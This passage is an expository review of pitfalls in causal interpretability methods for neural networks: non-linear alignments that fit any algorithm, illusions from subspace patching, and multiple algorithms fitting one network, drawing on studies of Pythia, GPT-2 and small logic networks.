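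Swapping a whole vector is a simpler safeguard. The copied vector is always one that the network produces, though it may never occur alongside the other tokens' vectors. But the swap also transfers everything else stored at that site. Testing the same swap in many contexts helps too, though no test set can cover them all.

### Alignments that can fit any algorithm

Instead of the rotation in DAS, a researcher could in principle use any reversible transformation, including one that bends and folds the space of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the transformation, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

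1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place and leave at least one neuron spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for modern networks. They prove that the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

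An example shows why the theorem is plausible. Suppose a network adds three digits x, y and z in one step, without computing x + y separately, and holds a different vector for each of the 1,000 inputs. A transformation can rewrite each vector as the sum x + y and a code that identifies the input. Swapping the sum from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) combines a sum of 9 with the code for (1, 2, 3). No input produces that combination, so the transformation can turn it back into any unused vector that makes the network output 12. The swap succeeds, but the calculation 9 + 3 is built into the transformation.

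The theorem shows only that such a transformation exists. To test whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced DAS's rotation with a reversible neural network. They first used the task of comparing two pairs of objects. IIA for the equality variables fell sharply by the third layer with linear transformations, as in the original study, but was nearly perfect at every layer with non-linear ones. The most flexible transformations scored above 80% even on networks with random weights.

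One algorithm still failed, with IIA for the identity of the first object staying around 50% whatever the transformation. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the information was present and suspect that their reversible network was too small to use it.

They then tested name completion in Pythia, a family of language models, using four sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear transformations gave 100% IIA for all four models before the models were trained. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer transformation scored almost perfectly throughout training. Linear transformations came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained.

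These results are a strong reason to repeat the search on an untrained network, as the equality and Alpaca studies did. Another control is to give the search arbitrary labels and see how well it fits them. Researchers developed this control for probes, and Sutter and colleagues note that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied it to interchange methods in 2024.

Testing on new inputs helps only if they differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. The near-perfect scores came from held-out examples, so the transformations had not merely memorized individual pairs. But IIA was low when the training and test sets used different names. For this task, testing on new names was therefore a much better safeguard than testing on new sentences with familiar names.

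The usual response is to allow only linear transformations, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Muratore and Mathis do this in their 2026 method, citing Sutter and colleagues. But a network may store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of this in recurrent networks. A high linear score is therefore more informative than a high non-linear one, but a low linear score may mean only that the restriction was wrong. The "dilemma" Sutter and colleagues describe is that nobody has a principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

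In their 2026 benchmark, Méloux and colleagues add three safeguards against contrived alignments: giving each variable a separate group of low-level variables, disturbing the variables that the explanation leaves out, and intervening on several variables at once. They say that these reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Linear swaps can also mislead. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that a single direction can combine two parts of a vector, neither of which carries information to the output in ordinary runs. One part varies with the input but doesn't affect later layers. The other can affect later layers but normally stays constant.

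A swap can produce the predicted answer even if the site plays no part in the network's ordinary computation. Suppose a site holds two numbers. The first is 0 or 1 depending on the variable, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is normally always 0, but the output would change if it rose. With the base at (0, 0) and the source at (1, 0), swapping along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) gives (0.5, 0.5). This raises the second number, which can change the output to the predicted answer.

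Swapping the whole site would reveal this, because it gives (1, 0), with the second number unchanged. The same comparison raised this concern about the name-completion results for GPT-2 Small, where swapping one learned direction in an MLP weakened the model's preference for the right name but swapping the whole MLP activation didn't. Grant and colleagues point out that swapping along such a direction necessarily creates an unusual state, since it changes something that never varies on ordinary inputs.

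Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, they argued that the supposed illusions might come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) highlight another argument from the reply, that researchers can still use directions found by DAS to predict and control the network's behaviour.

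That is a good defence if the goal is prediction and control. It doesn't establish that the network uses the direction on ordinary inputs, which is what most people would take "the network stores the variable here" to mean. To test that claim, a researcher should compare the effect of swapping the direction with the effect of swapping the whole site. If swapping the direction has a large effect and swapping the whole site has none, the direction probably works through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The reverse result is less decisive, because a whole-site swap can succeed by copying something other than the variable.

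### Several algorithms that fit one network

Two conflicting algorithms can both score 100%, even without a flexible transformation. For example, a network might hold x, y and z in three separate neurons and add them in one step, without first computing x + y or y + z. Every swap agrees with an algorithm that adds x and y first if the experimenter pairs x + y with the first two neurons, and with an algorithm that adds y and z first if the experimenter instead pairs y + z with the last two.

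Testing more pairs won't settle which algorithm is right, because each algorithm's predictions are all correct at its own site. Swapping each number separately is more useful, as with GPT-2's addition, because it shows that the network hasn't yet combined any of them. Both algorithms still accurately summarize how the network responds to those swaps, and they conflict only if they are read as the order in which the network adds the numbers.

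Méloux and colleagues counted such alternatives in networks small enough for an extensive search. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". The researchers listed 56 formulas and tested two of them. Both formulas had alignments with an IIA of 100%, and there were 159 such alignments in all.

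They also tried the opposite approach, finding a circuit that reproduces the network's answers and then interpreting its neurons. This gave 85 circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. These don't come from interchange tests, but they suggest that the ambiguity isn't limited to IIA.

The researchers then repeated the search on networks trained to compute logical operations. Among networks with at least one perfect alignment, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 when each hidden layer was increased from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of all the trained networks had exactly one.

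Some of these alternatives are less troubling than they look from the count alone. The same algorithm at two different sites counts as two incompatible explanations, but the network may just be passing a variable from one layer to the next. Two true-or-false inputs also allow only four combinations, so there are few cases where rival algorithms make different predictions. A task with more varied inputs has many more input pairs on which their predictions differ.

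Méloux and colleagues also trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on several logical operations at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of operations rose from one to four, but did not fall significantly further beyond four. They had expected the number to fall because a network with more to compute has less spare capacity.

It isn't clear how far this applies to language models, which perform many more tasks but also have far more neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Scale therefore doesn't remove ambiguity about circuits, but the researchers didn't count perfect interchange alignments in that network, so we don't know whether the same is true of IIA.

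Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments either. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not always need a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can likewise accept several algorithms that work equally well.

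To find out which steps the network takes, a researcher needs to test the competing algorithms directly. If two algorithms use the same site, input pairs for which they predict different answers can distinguish them. If they use different sites, swapping both at once may help, because sites that pass individually can fail when swapped together. If both algorithms still pass, the evidence supports only what they have in common.
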